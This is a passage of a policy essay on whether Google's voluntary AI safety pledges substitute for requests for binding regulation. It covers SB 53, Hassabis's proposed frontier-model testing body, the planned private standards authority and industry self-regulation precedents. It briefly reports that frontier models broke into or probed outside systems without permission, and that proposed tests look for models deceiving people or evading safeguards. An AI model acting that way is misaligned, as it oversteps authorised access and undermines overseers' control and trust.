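California's exception may matter more for Google's limited releases in 2026. On 30 September Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected cyber security specialists, who could use it to look for flaws in software. This looks more like use than evaluation, so a transparency report was arguably due that day, 13 days before the date on Argon's card in Google's index. But Google may have published an earlier version of the card or a separate report. Google has a stronger case for the exception with Gemini 4 Carbon, because it planned to use the limited stage partly to gather feedback and improve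 the model's guardrails.

### What is still voluntary

The most important promise not required by law is early access for governments. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code requires a company to give a model to a government institute before release, and the American preview arrangement of June 2026 is voluntary too. The EU can use its enforcement powers to examine a model, but this is not a routine test before launch.

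Google can also still choose whether to name its testers in public. In the United States, it can choose whether to use testers at all, subject to its own framework. California requires only summaries, so longer reports with test scores and outside groups' findings, such as the one Google published in June 2025, remain largely voluntary. So does telling rival developers about a newly discovered danger through the Frontier Model Forum.

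Seoul commitment IV, the promise not to release a model whose risks are intolerable, has become partly enforceable. In California, Google must follow the limits in its framework, but it sets those limits itself. In the EU, the Commission can disagree with Google's judgement and order a model off the market. British ministers still have no general power to do that. Google could also release its next model before giving it to UK AISI, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, without breaking any of these laws.

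## What would the standards body proposed by Demis Hassabis add?

On 14 July 2026, less than eleven months after the parliamentarians wrote to him, Hassabis proposed an American body to test frontier models before release in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. In its final form, the body would add an outside judge and a serious penalty, both of which Google's earlier pledges lacked. A model that failed its tests could not go on sale in the United States. The body would do much less to inform the public about those models, because the proposal treats publishing a model card only as a practice to encourage and sets no deadline for it.

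The body did not exist in early December 2026. By then Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a private one without government oversight.

### The June order and the freeze on Anthropic's models

The proposal followed six confusing weeks in American policy that began with President Trump's executive order on Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) dates to 1 June. Under the order, developers can volunteer to show the government a model before release, as Google later did with Gemini 4 Argon. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the government can see a model up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Little else is public, and in early November The Information reported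 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic disabled both. The company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return without any established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first limited GPT-5.6 to government-vetted partners. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that both companies thought the government had overreacted to the safety problems it had found.

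Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in his interview with Axios. A company that may lose its best product overnight has an interest in knowing the rules in advance, even if they are strict. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's own testing body, also lost its director, Chris Fall, who resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

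### From benchmark to compulsory test

Under the proposal, a model would go through four steps:

1. The body sets thresholds on a group of benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, and updates them as AI improves. A model that meets them is "Frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether or not its developer publishes the weights. Other models are exempt.
2. The developer voluntarily shares the model with the body up to 30 days before release.
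3. The body tests it, together with federal agencies and the US National Labs. The tests cover cyber security, biological threats and other severe risks, and look for signs that the model deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards.
4. Once the tests have proved "effective and robust", sharing stops being voluntary, and a frontier model must pass them before its developer can deploy it in the US market.

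The benchmarks would settle an argument that the White House commitments left open, because they would replace the phrase "overall more powerful" with a score. A drawback is that a developer cannot know a model's scores until there is something to test, whereas it knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training begins.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could hand over its model the day before launch and still have shared it "up to 30 days before release". The outside groups that examined Gemini 2.5 Pro needed several weeks. Requiring the full 30 days would constrain a company that releases models as quickly as Google now does. To launch Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, Google would have had to submit it by 19 October, before any customer had used its predecessor, Gemini 4 Carbon.

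The fourth step depends on what counts as passing, which Hassabis does not explain. A high score on a test for dangerous abilities is a bad result. If the body judged models on abilities alone, the most useful ones would all eventually fail, since the same skills serve defenders and attackers. If it also considered safeguards, it would have to measure how well they hold up against determined attackers, which is harder. Tests also become outdated quickly. Gemini 3 Pro scored far higher on an older version of Google's hacking test than on a newer one, so its result would have depended on which version the examiners used.

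Hassabis's proposal partly addresses the problem of tests becoming outdated. The body would revise its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write its own, which it would keep secret so that developers could not train their models on the questions. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, three former officials and policy specialists, doubt that this is enough, because models change between tests and the science of measuring them is immature. They would rather certify a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring than a single model at one point in time.

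The proposal would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger becomes serious enough. Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments contain anything similar. In Seoul, each company promised to hold back its own model if it could not control the risks, which is hard to do while rivals carry on.

Less than three weeks earlier, Google had published a milder plan, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which calls for a "frontier AI regulatory organization" also funded by industry and supervised by a federal agency. Before releasing a model, the developer would attest that it had followed its own published safety framework and applied appropriate testing standards. Auditors would check the developer's procedures once a year. Compulsory outside examinations of the models themselves are a longer-term possibility. Walker (2026), in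 *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, described even the audits as "voluntary".

An attestation requirement could have been useful in March 2025. Someone at Google would have had to sign a statement about the testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and would presumably have first asked whether the company had finished its severe-risk tests.

### Where FINRA gets its power

Hassabis modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. But firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, so a firm that it expels loses its business.

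The other half of FINRA's power comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises it. According to Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, FINRA itself writes and enforces rules that bind its members with the force of law. The SEC must approve the rules and can add to them or delete them. A firm that disagrees with a decision can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Congress has set up similar arrangements for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

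No developer has to join the Frontier Model Forum, and no agency backs it. The voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan would have the same weakness, because a company that disliked the tests could decline to take them.

Thomas concludes that the full version needs an act of Congress to make membership compulsory, give the rules legal force and create an exception to antitrust law. Without waiting for Congress, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, which would protect them from antitrust claims, and the government could refuse to buy AI from companies that did not meet the resulting standards. Thomas had proposed a FINRA for AI in April, so is not neutral about the idea, but acknowledges its gaps and describes enforcement as the least developed part of the plans.

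Whether such a body favours its members depends largely on who sits on its board. FINRA's board has 12 governors from the public and 10 from industry. Hassabis told Axios that he also wanted an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Google's white paper calls only for a mixture of independent directors and industry representatives. Thomas would give independents two or three more seats than industry, and thinks they need an activist investor's skills more than an eminent academic's.

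In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had failed to oversee the Nasdaq stock market properly and that traders had gained undue influence over its regulatory work. The resulting order led to FINRA's public majority. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that on 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let it reverse that majority. Industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two, although the audit committee would keep its public majority. FINRA argues that the conflict of interest behind the order ended when its predecessor sold Nasdaq in 2006. That is a fair point about Nasdaq, but the request shows that an independent majority can come under pressure long after the scandal that produced it. A law creating an AI body would need to set the balance of governors itself rather than leave it to the body's own rules.

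Nguyen and colleagues have a more basic worry about who funds the testing. They compare an AI tester funded by developers to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debts they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They suggest that industry should pay for shared testing equipment, but only neutral funders should pay for the work of deciding what counts as safe.

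### From a federal plan to a private one

Hassabis wanted the body running "before year-end", and for a few days in July this looked possible. Bloomberg reported that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had helped develop a plan for a similar regulator under the SEC, and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised Hassabis's proposal, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it "thoughtful", according to Fortune (2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and usually an opponent of technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wanted binding rules but preferred a government agency like the one that regulates aviation.

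The federal plan then stalled. The White House drafted an executive order, but Stan reported that it failed to win enough support inside the administration. In *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李, a reporter for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more.

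The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had begun talking before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for developers to coordinate on testing and audits. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on an idea from Hassabis.

On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described the result, a private body with no government oversight that the companies hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to 李, the companies planned for it to:

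- support outside testing of models before deployment;
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- certify independent auditors;
- specify how developers should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made.

The last task is directly relevant to the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The authority could decide, for example, that "deployment" includes any public release, or that a safety report is due on launch day. But Google, as one of the three founders, would then help decide what its own promises meant.

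The companies had not decided whether the authority would test models itself or leave testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which some of those involved thought had too few resources. They also had not decided who could join. They did not expect to include Meta or many open-weight developers in the first round of assessments, so the authority might begin without the companies that most need outside pressure.

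By early December the three companies do not appear to have launched the authority or named anyone to run it. Those under discussion in September for chief executive, chair or scientific adviser included:

- Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump;
- Arati Prabhakar, who directed President Biden's science office;
- Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state;
- David Friedberg, an investor;
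- Beth Barnes, who founded METR;
- Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

The working group had not formally approached all of them. Barnes and Christiano know the subject well, but each has a tie that the authority would need to manage, since it might certify METR as an evaluator and oversee OpenAI as a developer.

Meanwhile, the US government has become more active again. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that a White House task force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. These are presumably the auditors that Google and five other companies agreed to in the accord of 29 September. Members of Congress have also proposed three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The strictest, the SAFE AI Act,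 would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before even internal use. Most of that act would take effect only 18 months after passing, and none of the three bills is law.

### Is it a cartel?

On 13 September Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez did not object to safety rules as such. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Gomez wrote "the dispute is over who writes them", who takes part and whose interests the rules protect. Cohere had signed the White House and Seoul commitments, which were voluntary promises that governments helped to write.

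None of the three laboratories appears to have answered Gomez directly, but Hassabis's July proposal could serve as a partial reply. Any organisation whose model met the benchmarks could become a "Frontier Lab". Smaller companies below the threshold would face no tests, and the board would include representatives of open-source developers.

The exemption deals well with costs, but it doesn't answer Gomez's complaint, which was about power. A company below the threshold would have little say over rules that it would have to obey as soon as it built a model above the threshold. It might also lose customers in the meantime. Hassabis told Axios that the frontier label would be a "prestige kind of asset", and a bank choosing between two suppliers may well prefer the one whose model has passed an official test.

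Thomas offers a better reply, which is to have the supervising agency set the threshold for membership instead of the industry body, whose existing members would have an interest in setting it to suit themselves. Member companies would jointly elect the industry governors, so no large developer would be guaranteed a seat. Thomas also argues that taking part would cost very little compared with training a frontier model.

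All these safeguards need a government supervisor, which the September plan lacks. The charge is therefore much stronger against the private authority than against what Hassabis proposed in July. It is strongest on a slowdown, which Amodei had called for the day before Gomez wrote and which Altman, Musk and Hassabis had supported. Competitors who jointly agree to produce less are doing what cartels do, even if their reason is good. This is a reason to have a public authority approve any slowdown, but it doesn't rule one out.

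Others doubt self-regulation for reasons largely unrelated to competition. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, accepts that such bodies could be part of AI regulation but says they could never be all of it. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and politicians sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding another organisation.

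### Deadline, judge, penalty and publicity

The table compares the pledges with the July proposal and the private authority.

| | White House and Seoul pledges | Hassabis's body, voluntary stage | Hassabis's body, compulsory stage | Private authority, as planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | None for reports on a model | Sharing up to 30 days before release | A pass before US release | Not announced |
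| Judge | None | The body tests models | The body decides whether a model passes | Undecided |
| Penalty | Embarrassment | None named | No access to the US market | Not announced |
| Publicity | Promised, without a date | Model cards encouraged | Model cards encouraged | Not announced |

The compulsory stage has a stronger deadline and penalty than the pledges. A company could not launch until it had finished its part of the testing. Losing the American market would hurt Google far more than a fine under California's SB 53. The penalty may be too large, since officials might hesitate to impose it for a minor fault. Thomas suggests lighter penalties, such as extra tests or closer monitoring, with suspensions and large fines for major violations.

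The body would decide whether a model was safe enough to release, but it would not judge whether a company had kept its promises to the public. The parliamentarians would still have had nowhere to take a complaint about a late model card or an unnamed tester. The annual audits in Google's white paper come closer, because they would check whether a company had followed its own framework. However, the company could respond and plan corrections before the auditors finished their report, and the report would go confidentially to the regulator.

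If the compulsory stage had been in force in March 2025, Google would have had to submit Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it on 25 March, provided that an "experimental" release counted as deployment. The proposal does not define deployment. Judging by Google's own results, the model would probably have passed. The public would then have known that an outside body had tested it, which they did not know at the time. But Google could still have published the model card and the cyber warning weeks late, and UK AISI would have had no part in the process unless the Americans invited it.

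The proposal would require less public disclosure than SB 53 already does, so a federal law that copied Hassabis's plan and overrode state laws would leave the public with less information than it gets now. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a detailed finding about a model's hacking ability could help a hostile government. Nguyen and colleagues suggest dividing the results into three levels: ratings that anyone can read, findings that only the developer sees, and classified details of dangerous abilities. The public ratings would place very little burden on Google and could appear on the day a model is released.

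## Do voluntary pledges take the place of regulatory asks at Google?

Google's record on testing and disclosure up to mid-2026 fits the claim that pledges took the place of regulatory asks. The company made public promises on both in 2023 and 2024, but it does not appear to have asked any government to make either compulsory, and it opposed a California bill that would have required testing. This began to change in June and July 2026, when Google proposed a regulatory organisation for frontier AI and Demis Hassabis called for compulsory tests. The evidence that Google made its promises to prevent a law is much weaker.

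A regulatory ask is a company's public request that a government adopt a specific binding rule, such as "Developers must publish their test results by release day." "AI should be regulated" is too vague to count, because no legislator could turn it into a clause. The claim is that Google does not make regulatory asks on subjects where it has already made a voluntary commitment, and that it would be more likely to make them if it had no commitment to point to.

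Anyone can check the first half of that claim against the public record. The second half is harder to check because nobody can observe what Google would have done if it had signed no pledges. It might still not have asked for regulation, since companies seldom request rules that bind themselves.

### Three accounts of why a company signs

One account is that companies offer pledges to prevent legislation. Another is that pledges let companies and officials try out a rule before a legislature adopts it. A third is that pledges have little to do with law, and companies sign them to look responsible and stay on good terms with governments.

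| | Heading off law | First draft of law | Reputation and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the company signs | When a law looks likely | When officials are preparing a law | When the public or a government is paying attention |
| What it does about a bill on the same subject | Opposes it and points to the pledge | Supports it, or proposes amendments | Stays quiet, unless the bill is costly |
| How it treats the pledge later | Neglects it once the threat has passed | Keeps it until the law replaces it | Keeps the parts that people can see |

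People at the same company can support a voluntary pledge for different reasons. Google's lobbyists may value a pledge because it makes a bill look unnecessary, while its safety researchers may hope that a bill will follow.

### When does a pledge pay?

The first account rests on simple economics. A pledge pays when its cost is below the fall in the chance of a law multiplied by the cost of that law:

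c < (p₀ − p₁) × L

Here c is the cost of the pledge, p₀ is the chance of a law without it, p₁ is the chance with it, and L is what the law would cost the company.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a testing law would cost a company $200 million and has a 30% chance of passing. A pledge that costs $5 million cuts the chance to 20%. The pledge reduces the company's expected costs from the law by 10% of $200 million, or $20 million, for a net gain of $15 million. If the pledge cut the chance by only one percentage point, it would save an expected $2 million, which is less than the pledge costs, so it would not be worth making.

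The calculation changes when rivals face the same law. If six of seven companies sign, the chance of the law may fall by nine points instead of ten. The seventh then gains $18 million for nothing, and would have to spend $5 million to gain another $2 million. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes this as a basic difficulty with self-regulation, because the whole industry suffers when it fails. This may be one reason governments announce AI pledges with all the signatories present, so that any absence is embarrassing.

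Signing a pledge is also much cheaper than keeping it. Keeping it pays when

k < q × (d × L + R)

where k is the cost of doing what the company promised, q is the chance that outsiders notice a breach, d is how much a known breach would raise the chance of a law, and R is the damage to the company's reputation. Say that $4 million of the $5 million goes on running the tests and publishing the results. A known breach would raise the chance of the law by five points, which costs $10 million in expectation, and would do $2 million of damage to the company's reputation. If outsiders have an even chance of noticing, a breach costs $6 million on average and the company should keep its promise. If they have a one-in-four chance, it costs $3 million and the company does better by quietly breaking it.

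This suggests that companies will neglect promises that outsiders cannot check, such as those on protecting model weights. It explains Gemini 2.5 Pro less well, because anyone could see at launch that the model had no card. Google may have expected the other consequences to be minor. It had set no deadline, and in March 2025 neither the US nor the UK seemed close to passing a general law on AI safety.

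The formula leaves out two things that matter for Google. First, a company that has kept its pledge already does much of what the law would require, so complying would cost it less. If the law also forced careless rivals to do the same, the company might even benefit, and would then have reason to ask for it. Second, a pledge can make a law more likely by showing legislators that the rule is workable.

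*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) formalises the first account. In its model, citizens have to spend time and money organising before they can win a law. A company can therefore deter them by voluntarily giving them enough of what they want that the fight is no longer worth the trouble. This leaves its opponents better off, whereas a company defending a market deters newcomers by making it harder for them to compete.

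Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. Companies cut their releases where membership rose. So pledges made under threat can bring real improvements, and the public may gain if it gets most of the benefits of a law without having to fight for one. But conservationists are also customers, neighbours and employees, and a company might cut pollution to please them even if it did not fear a law. The result therefore supports the first account but does not rule out the third.

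### What happened in the chemical industry

The closest precedent for the AI pledges is probably Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry's trade association adopted in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984. In polls, favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so even a careful company suffered for the others' failures.

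Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce waste, for example, but didn't specify by how much. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress once a year. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The Seoul commitments have a similar design, in which each company sets its own danger thresholds.

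In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox assessed what the programme had achieved, using US government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. The plants belonged to about 1,500 companies, of which about 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. These members were mostly large companies and owned about a third of the plants.

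To compare plants fairly, King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, since some are far more dangerous than others. To account for differences in plants' size and products, they calculated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size in a given part of the industry, and measured how far each plant was above or below that figure. They then compared how quickly members and non-members improved from one year to the next.

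They found three things:

- **Who joined.** Large and well-known companies were more likely to belong, and so were companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business.
- **Whether members improved faster.** They did not. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members.
- **What happened to the industry.** Its toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Improvement sped up after 1990, but only among companies outside the programme.

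The second finding is less certain, because the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. That test relies only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more scrupulously in the early years, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that the programme sped up its members' progress, but weaker reason to think that it slowed them down. It did not measure accidents or emergency planning, which the codes also covered.

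King and Lenox suspected that some companies had joined to hide among better ones, since outsiders can't tell from membership whether a company does the work. They contrasted the chemical industry's programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies run. The institute twice passed its own assessments to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. It also had fewer members, and they competed less with one another. Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, but like the chemical industry, it has no regulator behind the pledge. Its companies also compete more fiercely than either comparison suggests is healthy.

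Self-regulation can improve under criticism. By 2002 the chemical industry had added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to an industry official quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later concluded in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes rely on clear, impartial checks and on either pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. He cited a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care improve.

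This is a poor precedent for the accord that Google signed in September 2026. President Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), which the chemical companies had already tried. The accord's external auditors are closer to what King recommends, but they report to each company's own board, which is unlikely to punish the company.

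King and Lenox's comparison of members and non-members in the chemical industry also depended on a law that made both publish their emissions. They thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. It would be very hard for frontier AI, because if companies publish different tests on different dates, nobody can tell whether those that signed a pledge became safer than those that did not.

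### What Google's executives said when they signed

Google's leaders have never claimed that pledges make law unnecessary. Sundar Pichai wrote in the Financial Times in January 2020 that AI needed regulation. When Google signed the White House commitments in July 2023, Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote that they would support the efforts of the G7, the OECD and national governments. Tom Lue's comment on the Seoul commitments in May 2024 was about best practices.

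These statements are friendly to governments, but none contains a regulatory ask. The documents Google signed go further than its executives did, since the White House commitments anticipate binding rules and the 2026 accord allows for them. This favours the first-draft account, although the White House chose the wording in 2023 and Google only accepted it.

The accord's timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Members of Congress made several proposals in the months before it. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have made large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In July, members of both parties introduced a House bill on audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). On 14 September, Stan reported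 on the Senate bill to block unsafe models, and 15 days later Pichai signed the accord, which included audits but no public reports. A company trying to head off a law might well offer only part of what the law would require.

But September 2026 was also a bad month for the industry's reputation. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic researcher's widely shared resignation over the risk of self-improving AI, and disclosures by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that their models had broken into or probed outside systems without permission. Meanwhile, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Companies had good reason to want better publicity whether or not they feared Congress. The White House also chose the date of the signing, as governments had in 2023 and 2024, so the timing may reflect officials' aims more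 than Google's strategy.

Google's later conduct also fits more than one explanation. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card two months after President Trump revoked the previous administration's order on AI testing, as one would expect if Google kept its pledges only under threat of law. It published model cards more promptly later in 2025, but by then California's SB 53 was only one of several pressures on it.

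### The test of SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047 was the best test of how Google would respond when a legislature tried to make the company's promises binding. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and the state Senate approved it 32 to 1 in May, the same month Google signed the Seoul commitments.

The bill would have required developers to test their most powerful models, those that cost more than $100 million to train, for the ability to help with mass-casualty weapons, highly damaging cyber-attacks and attacks on public infrastructure. It would also have protected whistleblowers, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed amendments that would have required outside audits from 2028. Google had already promised to test for most of these dangers, first at the White House and then in Seoul.

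Google opposed the bill, claiming in a letter to legislators that it would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). The company said little about whistleblower protection and declined to comment on it.

Business groups used the voluntary commitments as an argument against the bill. California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) urged legislators to vote no and support a national approach instead, "which is why many of our members have signed on" to the White House commitments. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association to which Google belongs, opposed the bill and supported voluntary measures in the same statement. These statements are the most direct evidence for the first account. But neither group was speaking for Google alone,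 and an argument lobbyists found useful in 2024 may not have been Google's reason for signing in 2023.

Google's defenders can reply that SB 1047 went far beyond the pledges. The bill would have made developers liable for some harms that other people caused with their models, and required them to be able to shut a model down completely. It would also have required companies that rent out computing power to collect information about their customers. A company could oppose these requirements and still want a law on testing. In its request for a veto, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) agreed that regulatory efforts on AI safety were "critical" but objected to this bill's approach.

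Anthropic's conduct makes this reply less convincing for Google. Anthropic also disliked parts of the bill, but it proposed amendments that would "distill the bill to its safety core". It noted that this core resembled the safety frameworks that leading laboratories had already adopted, citing Google DeepMind's as an example. This is consistent with regarding pledges as a basis for law. Google's letter was long and may also have suggested changes, but Google did not become known for offering to support a narrower version.

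Some Google staff disagreed with the company about making safety tests a legal duty. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported a statement by current and former employees of leading laboratories, including Google DeepMind, that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm.

Wiener wanted a law because nobody knew who would run these companies in five years or what pressure for profit they would face. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies (California Governor's Office, 2024).

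SB 53, the narrower law that followed a year later, fits the first-draft account better. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *What They Are Saying* names Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that had made voluntary commitments, and says the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field". If Google signed its pledges to prevent a law, they partly backfired, because they gave legislators a text to copy and evidence that companies could tolerate it.

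Still, legislators rather than Google treated the pledges as a draft for legislation. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, Anthropic supported SB 53, two business groups opposed it, and three more, including CCIA, opposed it unless legislators amended it. Google does not appear to have taken a public position. By then it had published a safety framework and was already preparing model cards, so the law would have required little more of it and would have bound rivals such as xAI that published less. That would have made SB 53 an easy bill for Google to endorse if it wanted its promises to become law.

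### What Google has asked for

Google does ask governments for rules, but usually for ones that would limit or unify its obligations. In its March 2025 response to the White House's request for ideas for a national AI plan, it asked for a federal law to override differing state rules, copyright exceptions for training AI, export controls that would not put American companies at a disadvantage, and more investment in energy and research. It also opposed broad disclosure duties that might reveal trade secrets, and argued that a developer should not be held responsible for every misuse of its model by others. When it signed the EU's code of practice, it complained again about trade secrets, and also about delay.

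Google made detailed regulatory requests on many topics, which makes the lack of one on safety testing more noticeable.

Google's June 2026 white paper is the closest the company itself has come to asking for regulation on testing. It proposes that developers attest to following their own safety frameworks, which is specific enough for a legislator to use. But the request is modest, because Google writes its own framework and California already requires the company to follow it.

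### Does Hassabis speak for Google?

In July 2026, Hassabis went further and asked for tests that would become compulsory. If that was Google's position, the claim that pledges take the place of regulatory asks was out of date by then.

There is some reason to think the proposal was Google's as well as Hassabis's. He signed it as chief executive of Google DeepMind. Axios reported that he had spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other laboratories, and he is unlikely to have done so without Google's knowledge. Google then joined talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about a standards body based on his idea.

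However, Axios called the proposal a "personal manifesto". Hassabis published it on his own Substack page and also signed as head of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. He does not say in it that Google endorses it. Google's white paper was milder, and in September Pichai signed an accord with no compulsory tests. When Pichai and Walker differ from Hassabis, they are better guides to what Google will ask of Congress.

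The gap between Hassabis's words and Google's commitments appeared again that autumn. When Amodei called for a slowdown, he promised to give outside evaluators access to Anthropic's systems, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Hassabis endorsed the call but, Lau and colleagues report, announced no similar commitment. He may find it easier to support a rule for everyone than to bind Google alone, which would be reasonable if he believes that a company acting alone only loses ground to its rivals.

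The July proposal is therefore best described as a regulatory ask by Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that Google has neither adopted nor disowned. It covers only testing. Even Hassabis has not asked for a law on disclosure, the subject of the parliamentarians' main complaint.

His proposal does not refute the first account either. A company that expects some kind of regulation may ask for the version it prefers. After the US government froze Anthropic's two best models in June, companies could no longer expect complete freedom if there was no predictable test. By September, the alternative might have been a Senate bill with stronger powers. In the earlier formula, a company can gain by lowering L, the cost of the law, as well as by lowering the law's chance of passing.

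Pledges have also become riskier. Lau and colleagues report that four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in September, alleging that the companies broke antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. The plaintiffs named Google even though Hassabis had promised nothing. A company that follows a statute is much less exposed to this kind of claim than one that agrees with its rivals to hold back, so Google now has a selfish reason to prefer law to pledges, at least on this subject.

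### The best case on each side

The case that pledges took the place of regulatory asks is strongest for the period from July 2023 to May 2026. Google twice promised to test its models and to be open about the results. During that period it opposed one bill that would have made testing compulsory, said nothing publicly about a milder one on disclosure, and asked the federal government to override state laws. Its trade association praised voluntary measures while opposing the first bill. Google could have done what Anthropic did, which had signed the same pledges and competed in the same market but helped to reshape the first bill and supported the second.

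There is a case that Google's voluntary pledges do not take the place of asking for regulation. Pichai called for regulation in 2020, before the company needed an excuse. Google later signed commitments that were meant to last only until regulation arrived, wording that a company trying to prevent regulation would have had reason to resist. It had serious objections to SB 1047, but so did the governor who vetoed the bill. It signed the EU's code when Meta refused. In 2026 it proposed a regulatory organisation of its own, and the head of Google DeepMind asked for tests that could keep Google's products off the American market.

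The first case is stronger on what Google did before June 2026, because a company can support regulation in general without committing to anything, and its response to a particular bill better shows its preferences. But this establishes only that pledges and regulatory asks did not go together, not that the pledges were the reason. Google may have disliked binding rules on testing for the usual commercial reasons, and signed the pledges because the White House and two friendly governments asked it to. If so, the third account best explains why Google signed, and the first fairly describes how its allies later used the signature.

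Google's response to the bills now before Congress will be better evidence than anything it has said so far. If it publicly supports a compulsory test or a deadline for safety reports, and still does when the bill looks likely to pass, the claim that voluntary pledges take the place of regulatory asks will no longer describe its policy. If it supports only the parts that override state laws, the claim will look stronger than it did in 2024.
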